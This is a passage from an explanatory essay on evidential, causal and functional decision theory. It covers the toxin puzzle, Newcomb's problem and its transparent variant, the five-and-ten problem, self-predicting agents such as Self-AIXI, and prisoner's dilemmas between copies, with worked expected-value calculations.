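and the decision is a common cause of the scan and the drinking. Deciding to drink is worth 10,000 − 500 = $9,500, and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. She should therefore decide to drink, and at noon she should carry out the decision without thinking about it again. Every arrow is an ordinary causal arrow that runs forwards in time.

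Spohn applies the same graph to Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and a second holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the agent to take the second box alone. If the agent's decision situation influences both the prediction and the act, then deciding to take only the second box causes the million to be there. Spohn concludes that a causal decision theorist should take only that box.

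Eells had already put the decision into the graph and reached the opposite conclusion. In his version some earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction:

prediction ← earlier factor → decision → act

In one of the two graphs, the agent's decision does not affect the prediction, and an agent who knows its decision learns nothing about the prediction from its act. In the other graph, the decision does affect the prediction. Spohn illustrates the difference with a smoker. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining is pointless. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would want to be rid of the desire.

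One difficulty is that in Newcomb's problem the agent often hears of the boxes only after the prediction, so its decision seems to come too late to influence it. Spohn answers that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when it deliberates. He compares this commitment to beliefs that people hold without ever having considered them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that the idea sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he sees no such weakness in his account of the toxin puzzle.

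The toxin puzzle has a further problem, however, because at noon the money is already settled and she could still choose not to drink. Spohn stipulates that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. For someone who can refuse, the decision is binding in the way the incumbent's contract to fight is, except that no other party is involved. Someone who can't refuse is unable to make such a decision, and the scanner will presumably detect that.

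Spohn also wants to show that his conclusion holds in an ordinary decision model, which leaves out the decision situation. Removing a common cause from a graph leaves its effects correlated, and the usual way to show this is with an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the scan to the drinking. Treating the drinking as an intervention would erase that arrow and the connection it represents. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the drinking to the scan, even though the scan comes first. This step deserves scrutiny, but he stresses that the arrow is only a trace of the missing common cause and does not stand for backwards causation.

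His reason is that the timing of the scan should not matter. If the scan took place after the drinking, the usual method would draw the arrow from the drinking to the scan and keep it. But one could also treat the two cases alike by discarding both arrows. In the full graph, forcing her to drink would not change the scan, whether it came before or after. Spohn's conclusion follows without the reversed arrow if one evaluates decisions instead of acts, since the decision to drink does cause the reward. The disagreement is then about whether the agent controls the decision or the act, and when. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* also recommends taking one box, but it uses causal models with some added non-causal knowledge instead of reflexive models.

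### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Spohn's older view was that an agent has no probabilities, or none that matter, for the acts it is choosing between. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If the view is right, it explains why an act has no causes in the agent's own model. An arrow into the act would need a mechanism that gives the act a probability in each situation, and the agent has no such probabilities.

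The thesis concerns only the present choice. Everyone agrees that people can predict their later acts, such as brushing their teeth tonight. Spohn thinks predicting a later choice from the situations one expects to face is much the same as forming a conditional intention. People can also predict one another's choices.

The main argument for the thesis relies on the idea that probabilities show themselves in bets:

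1. If someone gives a proposition the probability p, she regards p dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it is true.
2. If she is still choosing whether to perform an act, she can win a bet on the act by performing it.
3. The price she would pay therefore depends on how much the bet pays and on how much she likes the act, and does not measure how likely she thinks the act is.
4. There is then no fair price of the kind that premise 1 requires.
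5. She therefore has no probability for the act.

Suppose a woman in a café values tea at $3 and coffee at $2, and someone offers her a bet that pays out if she orders coffee. A $5 prize would make coffee worth $7 to her, so she would buy the bet at any price below $4 and then order coffee. The result depends on the prize:

| Prize if she orders coffee | Most she would pay | Price as a share of the prize |
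|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Nothing | 0% |
| $2 | $1 | 50% |
| $5 | $4 | 80% |
| $10 | $9 | 90% |

None of these percentages seems to be her probability of ordering coffee. Making the prize tiny doesn't help. She would then pay nothing for the bet on coffee and almost the whole prize for a bet on tea, which shows only that she prefers tea.

Premises 2 and 3 seem right, so the argument depends on premise 1. The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2002 that it rests on a flawed account of how to measure belief, because an agent's bet on her own act changes the situation it was supposed to measure. This can also happen with events that plainly have probabilities. If an insurer offered to pay a homeowner twice the value of her house after a fire, the price she would pay for the policy would be a poor measure of the risk of fire before the offer, even though that risk existed. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation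 Welcomes Prediction* (2016) likewise rejects the main arguments for the thesis and holds that it is rational to assign probabilities to one's options while deliberating.

Spohn's second argument does not mention bets. To choose between tea and coffee, the woman needs to know how much she would enjoy each, and the probability that she will order tea does not affect that comparison. So a model of her choice should leave it out. Spohn reports that Wlodek Rabinowicz, who examined both arguments in 2002, considered this one the stronger. Rabinowicz nevertheless concluded that deliberation need not prevent self-prediction. A probability that is useless for making a choice could still exist, and it can be useful for other things. For example, someone who is still deciding whether to go to a party can tell the host that she will probably come, which helps the host decide how much food to buy.

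In his 2012 article, Spohn accepts part of this. A reflexive model contains probabilities for the agent's acts because it represents the agent as knowing its own decision situation. But he maintains that these probabilities are not used to select the best act, so the ordinary model that guides the choice omits them. The householder with the forecaster is an unusual exception if she follows Lewis's version of CDT.

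Levi also worried that self-prediction would make decision theory empty. If the woman is certain that she will choose rationally, and can see that tea is better, she must give coffee a probability of zero. If an act with probability zero isn't a real possibility for her, then tea is her only option, and decision theory has nothing to advise her about. But "I certainly won't" doesn't clearly imply "I can't". A driver may be certain that he won't steer into a wall while knowing that he could.

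Joyce thought that beliefs about one's own decisions have a role even though they don't justify the decisions. In his view, an agent's belief that she is deciding to do something tends to make her do it, so she is free to adopt the belief without first collecting evidence that she will. Yang Liu and Huw Price take a middle position in *Heart of DARCness*. They think that the dispute is partly about words, but that the core of the crowding-out thesis is sound. One way to understand this core is that ordinary beliefs should fit the evidence, while a deliberating agent can override the evidence about her act by choosing differently. If the waiter tells the woman that she has ordered tea on 95% of her visits, she may reasonably expect to order it again, but it would be odd for her to order it because of that figure.

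This seems the most defensible version of the thesis. The betting argument shows only that one way of measuring the probability fails. But an agent who uses a prediction of its choice as a reason for the choice can make a serious mistake, especially when the prediction is certain.

### Acts the agent is certain it will not perform

A smoker who is certain that she will smoke cannot condition on not smoking, because E[U | A = a] is undefined when the agent assigns probability zero to act a. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore states the evidential formula only for propositions with a probability above zero.

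Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how even a careful agent could get into this position. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will perform exactly one act. If the program has an accurate description of itself and the world, that description gives every other act probability zero, so the program can't use the evidential formula to check whether another act would have been better.

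An obvious repair is to leave a little uncertainty about the act, so that every act has some positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent may then learn the wrong thing from the unlikely act. In their example, an agent will almost certainly choose badly, and will choose well only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and will take the $5 unless it is hit, which has a probability of one in a million. Repairing the damage would cost $8. Then

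E[U | takes 10] = 10 − 8 = 2

E[U | takes 5] = 5

and by the evidential formula it should take the $5, as it was going to. The $10 looks bad because taking it would be a sign of damage. The mistake confirms itself, much as the tribe's ritual did. The agent never takes the $10 in good working order, so it never sees that nothing bad would have followed.

The causal formula avoids both problems. An intervention sets the act regardless of its probability, so the agent can evaluate an act it is certain not to perform if its model has a mechanism for what would follow. In this example, taking the $10 is better by 5 because the risk of cosmic rays is the same either way.

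But Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is enough for a program that knows how it is built. The causal formula requires a graph in which the act is a single node, with arrows one can cut. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors, and one has to decide which of them make up "the act". They mention a machine that might overheat if it chose an act that takes a lot of computation. A graph that represents the choice as one node, set from outside, may leave out that effect.

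### Five dollars or ten

Some researchers have tried to do without probabilities by having a program prove what its acts would lead to. The simplest version of the difficulty they met is the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in their work on agents that are part of their own environment. A program can take $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. It knows the rules and its own code. It works as follows:

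- It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".
- If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
- If it finds none within a long time limit, it takes the 10.

This looks safe, because no true account of the rules could make the 5 seem better. Yet the program takes the 5. Call the following statement M: "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." The reasoning has several steps:

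1. Suppose there is a proof of M that is short enough for the program to find.
2. The program finds it and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of M is true.
4. It does not take the 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of M is true as well.
5. Hence, if M has such a proof, M is true. The program's own mathematical theory can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the rules and the code.
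6. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a theory that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The theory therefore proves M.
7. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the 5.

The program has made no logical error, and M is true, but M doesn't describe what would have happened if the program had taken the 10. The second half of M is true only because the program doesn't take the 10, and the program doesn't take the 10 because it has proved M. A person who says "if I took the 10, I'd get nothing" is making a claim about what would happen, and under the rules, that claim is false.

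One repair is to make the program do whatever it can prove it won't do. It first searches for a proof that it will not take the 10, and if it finds one, it takes the 10. If the theory proves only truths, this search will therefore find no such proof. The repair also blocks the argument above, because a proof of M would quickly lead to a proof that the program takes the 5 and so not the 10. If the first search is long enough to find that second proof, the program takes the 10, and step 2 fails.

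Another repair changes the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act it can prove leads to that outcome. Here it starts with $10 and might first look for a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 10". If it found one, it would take the 5 and get 5, so its theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof. The program moves on to "if I take the 10, I get 10", which follows from the rules, and takes the 10.

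The second program is safer because it acts only on a statement about the act it performs. If a conditional about that act were misleading, performing the act would make it false. The first program relied on a conditional about the act it rejected, which could not be refuted because the program never performed that act. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that a program like the second reliably picks the best act for which its theory can prove an outcome.

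The guarantee requires an unlimited search for proofs, which no real computer can carry out, and applies only when the program is analysing its own choice. Suppose it analyses a simpler program that always outputs "low", when "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. It can prove that the simpler program never outputs "medium". It can therefore prove that if the simpler program outputs "medium", it earns 3, and may report that "medium" is best. Where outcomes are uncertain, the program would have to condition on choosing an act, and acts with probability zero would cause problems again. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of what would follow from a choice that a program provably doesn't make.

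### Programs that take their own outputs as evidence

An agent can make this sort of mistake without being certain about its acts. *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2021 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, describes a related error in sequence models, which are programs, such as language models, that learn to continue a sequence of symbols. Suppose such a program learns from records of an expert's actions and then has to act itself. The expert often knew things that the records don't mention. When the program adds its own action to the sequence, it may treat the action as if the expert had chosen it, and so as evidence about what the expert knew.

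Suppose a treasure is in the left-hand or the right-hand field, with equal probability. The expert knows which, and searches the correct field nine times in ten. A search of the correct field finds the treasure half the time. The program has learned all this from the records, but nobody has told it where the treasure is this time. It happens to start on the left, finds nothing, and tries the left again:

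| Fruitless searches on the left | Probability of left if it treats its searches as the expert's | Probability of left if it treats them as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% |
| 2 | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 11% |

Each failed search of the left-hand field should halve the odds that the treasure is there, as it does in the last column. In the middle column, each search also multiplies the odds by nine, because the expert is nine times as likely to search the left-hand field when the treasure is there. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 4.5 with every failure, even when the treasure is in the other field.

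Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and propose to fix it by treating the program's own actions as interventions. On the graph, this removes the arrow from the treasure's location to the search but keeps the arrows from both to what the program finds. When the program watches the expert search left, it must still treat that action as evidence of the treasure's location, but it must not draw the same inference when it searches left itself. Ortega and colleagues show that a program can learn this distinction if its training uses different error signals for its own actions and the expert's.

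Treating a choice as an intervention leads to good choices here because the program's first search is unrelated to where the treasure is. If a technician had secretly given the program a hint that influenced its searches, those searches would carry information about the treasure's location, and treating them as interventions would discard that information.

### Agents built to predict themselves

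Other researchers have made self-prediction part of the agent's design. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment an initial probability, higher for simpler ones, and plans the best response to everything that might happen. It assigns no probabilities to its own future actions, because it computes them by planning.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this planning with prediction. It learns to predict its own acts from its past behaviour, just as it learns to predict everything else. It estimates what would follow if it performed each available act now and then behaved as it predicts it will, and it picks the act with the best estimated outcome.

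Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 now, or enter a room with two clearly marked levers that give rewards of 10 and 0. A planner assumes that it will pull the better lever, so it values the room at 10 and goes in. A self-predicting agent values the room at 10 times the probability it gives to pulling the better lever. If that probability is 70%, it goes in, sees which lever is better, pulls it, and becomes more confident that it will choose well. If the probability is 50%, it values the room at only 5, so it takes the 6 and never finds out that it would have chosen well. Any guarantee that a self-predicting agent will come to act as well as a planner therefore needs assumptions that rule out this kind of trap.

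Some programs cannot correctly predict their own output. If a program predicts whether it will output 0 or 1 and then outputs the other, any definite prediction it makes is wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will give a certain output with a probability above a given threshold. Programs can consult the oracle about themselves, and it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

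Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent, which answers a question that Catt and colleagues left open. They also show that an ordinary program can approximate the results as closely as one likes, but can't compute how close it is at any given time. The construction shows that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but gives little indication of how well a practical system could do it.

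In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents with beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. These agents predict their own acts together with what they will observe, so an act can be evidence about other parts of the universe. For example, an agent that sees itself cooperate may infer that similar agents will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues accept that this is EDT reasoning and regard it as the rational way for such agents to choose.

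How much similarity this requires depends on the payoffs. Suppose two agents built from the same model play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One of the agents thinks that with probability s the other will do exactly as it does, and that otherwise the other will toss a coin. Then

E[U | cooperate] = 1 + s

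E[U | defect] = 2 − s

and by the evidential formula it should cooperate if s is above one half. By the causal formula, with the other agent's chance of cooperating fixed, defecting is always better by 1.

Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason for an agent to expect some similarity from the start. A universe with two agents that run similar programs takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. A prior that favours simple universes therefore makes the agent's policy informative about its surroundings, and they prove that this always holds for the prior they use. But this result concerns only the agent's initial beliefs. Whether two actual agents are alike depends on how they came about, and an agent that has seen the other behave differently should lower its estimate of s.

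The program in the treasure hunt also treated its own acts as evidence, which was a mistake. It assumed that its searches came from the same process as the expert's, but they came from a program that didn't know where the treasure was. Meulemans and colleagues' agents are protected from this error only if the hypotheses they consider include the true universe, with a correct account of how they themselves choose. If so, their predictions converge on the truth. A treasure hunter that knew how it produced its searches could condition on them without being misled, because they would be equally likely wherever the treasure was.

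## Choosing when others have predicted one's policy

Other agents may have predicted an agent's decision and acted on their prediction, so the agent's situation can depend on how it decides. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In a treasure hunt, by contrast, the treasure's location doesn't depend on how the hunter decides where to dig.

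A woman stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. Its predictions have been right 99% of the time, both for people who took one box and for people who took two. Nothing she does now will change what is in the boxes. She cares only about how much money she gets.

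### Three calculations

In an ordinary causal graph, something has to explain why choices and predictions agree, such as a hidden predisposition that influences both. MacDermott and colleagues use a mechanised graph instead, in which the woman's decision rule does this job. Two paths lead from it to the money:

decision rule → act → money

decision rule → the predictor's mechanism → prediction → money

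Let p be the probability she gives to the million's being there before she chooses. Her expected winnings in dollars depend on which part of the graph she conditions or intervenes on:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Intervening on the act | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Intervening on the rule | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Her act is evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction. If she conditions on taking one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she conditions on taking both, the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

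Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from her rule to her act, so the act no longer carries information about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. Intervening on the rule keeps both paths, because both start from the rule. This gives the same figures as conditioning on the act, since the act reveals the rule and nothing in this graph influences the rule.

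The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for EDT and CDT to disagree. If it is right with probability R, the evidential formula favours one box when

1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

or when R is above 50.05%.

The three calculations also require different data. For the first, one could record what similar people took and how much they got. For the second, MacDermott and colleagues suggest telling people at random which boxes to take, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Those told to take both would get $1,000 more on average. For the third, one would have to assign decision rules at random before the predictor examined anyone.

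### When the agent sees the prediction first

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the woman to take only that box on seeing it full, and it is right about this 99% of the time. Her decision rule must cover both of the things she might see:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
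| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

If she sees the million, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 and taking one gives her $1,000,000. Her choice gives her no evidence about a prediction she has already seen, so EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. But someone who reasons like this follows the third rule in the table, and will nearly always find the second box empty.

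Under both theories, she should bind herself to the first rule before the prediction if she could, and pay up to $979,010 to do so. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that EDT would also have her pay for a blindfold, because without seeing the boxes she would face the original problem, take one box and probably get rich. This is awkward for EDT, because free information isn't supposed to make a rational agent worse off.

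She could do as well without binding herself by following the rule she would have bound herself to. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness". She has to evaluate decision rules instead of acts, and she has to stop conditioning on what she has observed. Evaluating rules is not enough on its own, because if she takes it as given that the box is full, the best rule is still to take both boxes.

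The obvious objection is that she can see the million and the thousand, and leaves the thousand behind for nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* replies with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the averages are

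would pay in the city: −0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,990

would not pay: −0.99 × 1,000,000 = −990,000

The difference is again $979,010, because the two problems have the same structure. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so EDT and CDT both advise against it. Many people think that the passenger should pay but that the woman should take both boxes, and *Functional Decision Theory* suggests that they are responding to how the stories are told. It acknowledges that the desert story has moral overtones, which seem to me important when treating people's judgments as evidence. The passenger made a promise to someone who saved their life, and that is a reason to pay on any decision theory that lets the passenger care about the promise.

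Threats are another example. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can perfectly predict a trading program and has written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The program can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if the program would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a program that follows CDT pays, and the researcher releases the virus. A program that chooses its rule without updating on the virus's release would refuse to pay, so the researcher never releases it. Similarly, a landlord who knows that a tenant will pay any rent increase has a reason to raise the rent.

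### Predictions that an agent could falsify

In the transparent problem, the predictor forecasts how the woman would respond to a full box. Some versions say instead that it forecasts what she will do, and that it is highly accurate. That description can contradict itself. Suppose her rule is to take one box only if the million is absent:

- If the predictor expects one box, it puts the million in. She sees it and takes both.
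- If the predictor expects both boxes, it leaves the second box empty. She sees this and takes one.

The prediction is wrong in either case, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about her. In a graph, the prediction and the act would each depend on the other, forming a loop among ordinary variables. Avoiding causal language doesn't help, because her rule also falsifies the purely statistical claim that predictions and acts agree 99% of the time.

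One could forbid such rules, as the philosopher Christopher Meacham does. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the decision rule. The predictor then correctly predicts that the woman would take both boxes if she saw that the second was full, and leaves it empty. She takes the empty box and gets nothing, but this doesn't falsify the prediction. The arrows run from rule to prediction and from prediction to act, with no loop, so any predictor accuracy can be combined with any decision rule.

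### Playing against an exact copy

Sometimes nobody predicts an agent's choice, but another agent runs the same program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two deterministic programs that are identical and know it. The payoffs are the same as for the two agents built from the same model. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

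Here the copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1 under the evidential formula, and EDT recommends cooperating. CDT still recommends defecting, because defecting is better by 1 whatever the probability that the copy cooperates.

Choosing a rule instead of an act doesn't change CDT's answer here. Both programs come from the same source code:

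my rule ← source code → the copy's rule

If an intervention changes the physical program on one machine, the program on the other machine stays the same, so an updateless version of CDT still defects. Whether the agent updates makes no difference, because it observes nothing before choosing.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an intervention on a logical variable, namely what the source code outputs. Changing that variable changes both programs:

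my act ← output of the shared code → the copy's act

On this graph, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so FDT cooperates. FDT needs logical causation to reach this result, because the two machines don't physically influence each other after the copying.

Soares and Fallenstein suppose that a CDT agent can rewrite itself before it is copied. Both copies will inherit the change, so the agent rewrites itself to cooperate and expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If the chance comes just after the copying, the agent declines, even though its payoffs and preferences are the same, because it now regards the other program as independent.

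Timing matters in Newcomb's problem too. On MacDermott and colleagues' graph, an updateless CDT agent takes one box because its rule physically influences the prediction. This assumes the rule was already in place when the predictor examined the agent. If the predictor used only an old copy of the agent's code, changing the agent's present rule would not physically affect the prediction, and the agent would again need logical causation to justify taking one box.

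### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they condition, intervene physically or intervene logically, and by whether they update on observations. Write A for the act, R for the decision rule and o for what the agent has observed:

| Theory | Quantity it maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given A = a, o] | One box | Both | Cooperate |
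| CDT | E[U given do(A = a), o] | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(A = a), o], logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given R = r] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(R = r)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(R = r)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent problem distinguishes theories that update from those that don't, and the copy problem distinguishes theories that use physical interventions from those that use logical ones. But EDT gives the same answers as updateful FDT in all three problems, and updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT, so distinguishing the theories within each pair requires other examples.

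For the first pair, MacDermott and colleagues point to a problem called XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she would not pay. The letter explains all this.

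Once she has the letter, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, so EDT recommends paying the $1,000. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so CDT and FDT recommend refusing. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000. *Functional Decision Theory* stresses that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the woman would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly. Updateless EDT avoids the mistake, because a policy of refusing is not evidence of termites.

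Updateless EDT and FDT can differ when a hidden factor, such as a lesion that makes people follow CDT and smoke, influences the agent's rule. Conditioning on a rule of smoking then raises the probability of the lesion, while intervening on the rule does not. MacDermott and colleagues doubt that such problems are well defined and suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT has the advantage of needing only statistical relations between rules and outcomes.

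### How would anyone learn a logical dependence?

*Functional Decision Theory* illustrates logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function, although neither influences the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink.

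FDT needs a graph that distinguishes these kinds of connection, and nobody yet knows how to obtain one. One can test whether a needle influences the weather by pushing the needle. Testing a logical arrow this way would require making a program return a different output everywhere while leaving it the same program, which is impossible. Rewriting both copies would show what a different program does. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem for FDT and think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. *Functional Decision Theory* calls it perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

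Exact copies are the easy case. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if it were written in another programming language or disguised. They also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so an agent that takes the dependence into account should cooperate. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, the agent should defect. The right choice under FDT thus depends on how strong the logical dependence is, and there is no general method for measuring it.

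*Functional Decision Theory* defends its approach by arguing that people already reason about such things fairly well. Mathematicians work out what would follow from a conjecture without knowing whether it is true, and most people notice when someone is predicting them. This makes it plausible that a workable method exists, but it doesn't provide a method for judging the case of two people who merely had similar educations, since their choices might agree for many reasons.

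Respecting logical dependence can also leave an agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The program follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and can predict the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9. The program predicts the 9 and writes 1, which is the best it can now do. It does worse than a player who couldn't predict the person's choice, because the person couldn't have counted on such a player to write 1.

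### The case for taking both boxes

In the original Newcomb problem, the argument for two boxes is short:

1. When the woman chooses, the opaque box is already full or already empty, and her choice can't change which.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. If one act turns out better than another in every situation that the agent might be in and can't affect, she should choose it.
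5. She should therefore take both boxes.

She knows without asking that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted her to have as much money as possible would tell her to take both boxes, whatever the opaque one contained.

Neal thinks the debate has lasted because people have not considered the problem concretely. A realistic version needs only an ordinary statistical predictor, since EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Suppose that half of all participants grew up in a city, that 70% of them take one box, and that 30% of the others do. A predictor that fills the box for everyone from a city is right 70% of the time. By the evidential formula, a participant who knows its accuracy but not its method would expect $700,000 from taking one box and $301,000 from taking both. Yet her choice can't change where she grew up, so taking only one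 box would lose her $1,000 without affecting whether that box is filled.

If she learned the method, she would know what was in the box, and EDT would also tell her to take both. Neal's definition of the problem excludes this by requiring that, given her choice, nothing she knows about herself affects how accurate she expects the prediction to be. So in his realistic cases, EDT tells her to take one box only if she does not know which of her characteristics the predictor used.

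Neal treats almost perfect prediction differently. He argues that it would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may always be. If such a simulation is conscious, as a functionalist view of consciousness implies, the woman can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and, in either case, wants the real participant to get the money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is the participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

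Neal recognises that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because part of the deliberation happens before the boxes are filled. Spohn's argument for taking one box also places the decision before the prediction, but without a simulation. Neal rejects that argument because people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

People who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, people who take both leave with $11,000, and everyone involved can foresee this. If decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want, it seems odd that following the correct theory would leave them with less money.

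Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could equally well reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that those people choose well. They add that the two groups had different options. Most of those who took one box were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most of those who took both were choosing between nothing and $1,000. Those who took both got the larger of the two amounts available to them.

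*Functional Decision Theory* answers that the predictor responds only to which boxes it expects people to take, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. The alphabetical predictor instead rewards a particular way of deciding. This answer rebuts the comparison between the two predictors, but it doesn't show that a woman whose box is already full would gain anything by leaving the $1,000.

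A stronger reply concerns step 4 of the argument for both boxes, which compares the acts by changing the woman's choice while holding the prediction fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this a mistake, like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer while arithmetic stays the same. If one instead holds fixed the agreement between the prediction and the choice, taking both boxes comes out worse. Each theory has its own version of step 4, so the step can't settle the dispute between them. A causal decision theorist can accept that and still maintain that the causal version is right, because the prediction is already in the past and its agreement with the choice is not.

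CDT's advice about binding oneself in advance creates a further difficulty. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the million to be there. She would not bind herself to give up smoking in the lesion problem, because it wouldn't reduce her risk of cancer. So CDT gives different advice in two problems that its defenders often treat as alike. Some of them, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to bind herself beforehand and then take both boxes if she hasn't.

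That position is coherent. The two sides agree on the average winnings of each rule and on the extra $1,000 in the second box. Comparing the rules' average winnings is relevant for someone who can still influence the prediction, and CDT implies this too. For someone already standing in front of the boxes, the argument from wealth needs the further premise that she should act on the rule it would have been best to have. The transparent problem shows how demanding that premise is, because there the same argument counts against EDT and requires her to leave money she can see.

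### Choosing a theory for a whole population

Sjölander also puts his policymaker's question to Newcomb's problem: which theory would earn the most if the whole population followed it?

Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Everyone who takes both boxes gets x, and everyone whom the predictor expects to take one box gets z. The average winnings under a theory are therefore

x × P(takes both) + z × (1 − P(predictor expects both))

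People who follow CDT take both boxes, and so do people who follow Sjölander's personal decision theory. People who follow EDT take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if the population's theory were set to CDT instead of EDT. Then CDT's average minus EDT's is

x − zΔ

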